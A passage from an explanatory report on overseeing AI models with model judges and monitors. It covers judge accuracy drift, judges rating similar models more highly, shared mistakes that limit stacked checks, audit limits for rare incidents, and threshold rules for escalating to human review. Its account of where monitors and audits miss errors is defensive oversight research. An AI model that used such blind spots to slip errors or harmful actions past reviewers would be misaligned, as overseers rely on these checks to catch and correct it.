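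All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The table gives the results for direct preference optimization, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published differences.

| Judge | Old judge's drop on newer answers | Gain from training a new judge on newer answers | Gain from continuing the old judge's training |
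|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 24B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

With this training method, each new judge was more accurate on newer answers than the old judge had been on older ones, so the newer answers weren't simply too hard to judge. When the judges learned only by imitating correct examples of judging, two of the three new judges fell short of the old judge's accuracy on older answers. Updating a judge did little harm on older models' answers, where its accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +2.1 points.

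In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training, by up to 10.2 points. A validation set that reuses training questions will therefore make a judge look better than it is. The study covered only small judges with special training, so a large general-purpose model may lose less accuracy as the models it judges improve.

### Why imperfect judges are still useful

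A judge can be useful without being reliable enough to make final decisions. A judge that is better than chance can raise the accuracy of a model's answers by filtering them. A monitor that catches half of all harmful events is better than none if reviewers can handle its false alarms.

Training on imperfect labels can even produce a model that is better than the model that supplied them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used small models to label examples for larger ones, with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the small models, after training on the tasks, were 4.1 points more accurate. Training on the small models' labels raised the larger models' accuracy by 7.4 points, about two thirds of the 11.2 points gained from training on correct labels.

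The larger model gained more when its initial mistakes differed from the small model's. Part of the gain came from knowledge that the larger model already had but hadn't been using, and part from knowledge that only the small model had. The small model got some test questions right that the larger model still got wrong after training on correct labels. When the larger model was trained on the small model's labels instead, its accuracy on these questions averaged 42%.

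Stronger models are also better judges on average. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to knowledge questions without an answer key. The more capable judges' scores depended more on the answering models' actual accuracy. If this continues, oversight will improve as models do. But the mistakes of better models may also become harder to find, as Zhou and colleagues observed with strong solvers, so a judge can improve and still miss a larger share of them.

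### Shared mistakes

Oversight also becomes harder if judges and the models they assess make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured this with a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Expected agreement is what that chance would be, given the models' accuracy, if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is about 0.42.

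All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like themselves. The link remained after allowing for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%. The two formats aren't equally hard, so the numbers don't measure how much the judge inflated each score, but the judge seems to have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

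A developer that compares two versions of a model could be misled in the same way if one version resembles the judge more. Many public rankings leave the judge itself out of the comparison, but this doesn't remove the bias towards similar models.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models on two collections of questions. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one with the models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

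If one judge misses 20% of flaws and a second judge makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, only 4% of flaws will get past both. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's misses, 10% will. Adding judges therefore helps less as models become more alike. The evidence that models are becoming more alike comes from multiple-choice tests on superseded models, so it may not hold for written work by current ones. Goel and colleagues also found only correlations, and proving that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

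### Comparing safeguards

Some safeguards make the verdicts more accurate, while others tell the developer how inaccurate they are.

| Safeguard | What it improves | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | Catches mistakes that a similar judge would share | Mistakes common to most models | A second capable model |
| Reference answer | Supplies an answer the judge might not work out | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, or a wrong reference | Writing and checking each reference |
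| Running the code | Replaces opinion with observed results | Defects on inputs outside the tests | Good tests and a safe place to run them |
| Formal proof | Settles whether each step is valid | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | Writing the proof in code |
| Human audit of a random sample | Measures both kinds of error | Rare errors, and errors that people share | Expert time |
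| Strong check for doubtful items | Corrects verdicts where the judge is unsure | Confident mistakes | Expert time or computation for part of the work |

Running code and checking formal proofs provide the strongest evidence, but neither can show whether a chatbot's advice is harmful. For that, a developer depends mostly on other model judges and on people. A judge from another model family costs little to try, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found it especially effective at filtering answers. Its independence still needs to be tested, because models from different developers may share many mistakes.

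An audit has to include items that the judge accepted. Reviewing only the flagged items reveals false rejections but no false acceptances. If people check 300 randomly chosen accepted items and find no mistakes, the error rate among accepted items is probably below 1%. (The 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of items checked.)

Random audits are much less informative about rare disasters. In Anthropic's wider search, the first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If people read 10,000 of those and found no incidents, the rest could still contain about 140,000. A developer can test how well a monitor catches rare events by running it on known or specially prepared examples, though these may differ from the real ones.

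### When a cheap check needs a strong one

People can't check everything, so a developer needs a rule for when a judge's verdict is enough. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines a cheap check with a strong one, such as inspection by a person. The cheap check gives each response a score w, meant to be the probability that the response is correct. The strong check uses more resources, and its verdict counts as the truth.

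They prove that if the score is calibrated, the best rule has two thresholds. It accepts responses with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and sends the rest to the strong check. If a false acceptance costs as much as A strong checks and a false rejection as much as B, then the rule is

accept if w > 1 − 1/A; reject if w < 1/B; otherwise use the strong check

With A = 10 and B = 4, the rule accepts responses that score above 0.9 and rejects those below 0.25. If both kinds of mistake are less than twice as bad as having to run a strong check, the strong check is never worth using.

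The rule sends every response scored between the two thresholds to the strong check, so only scores near 0 or 1 reduce how often the strong check runs. A calibrated check that gives every response the same score between the thresholds doesn't reduce it at all.

Real judges are often badly calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts the thresholds during use. The developer chooses what share of wrong responses it is willing to accept, say 5%. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong response, the acceptance threshold rises by 0.95 of a step if the response scored above it and falls by 0.05 of a step if it didn't. These movements balance out when one wrong response in 20 scores above the threshold. The rejection threshold adjusts in the same way when the strong check finds a correct response.

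The method also sends a small random share of the responses with high or low scores to the strong check. Otherwise, the developer would never learn about mistakes among responses that the cheap check confidently accepted. If the share is 10%, each of these results moves the threshold ten times as far as it otherwise would, because it also represents about nine similar responses that weren't sent to the strong check.

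The method guarantees that error rates stay within a margin of their targets, regardless of the questions or how inaccurate the initial check is. But the margin can be wide. With 10,000 wrong responses, random checks on 10% of the initial check's confident verdicts and a step size of 0.05, the guarantee at 90% confidence allows an error rate about nine percentage points above the target. In experiments, though, error rates settled close to a target of 15%.

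Kiyani and colleagues tested it on sudoku puzzles, checking each digit as a model proposed it. The targets in the table apply to both false acceptances and false rejections.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Error target of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Error target of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Error target of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
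| Error target of 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a target of 5%, the method kept 80% of the benefit of strong checking while using 39% of the checks. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores from weaker checks were less decisive. It solved 60% of those problems with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. Developers will therefore probably need more human checking on difficult work.

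As with judges that abstain when unsure, the guarantee covers only the average, so errors can be much more common on one subject. Kiyani and colleagues suggest letting the thresholds depend on the content as well as the score, though this would require more complex methods. Until then, a developer can audit important subjects separately, which requires more human checks.
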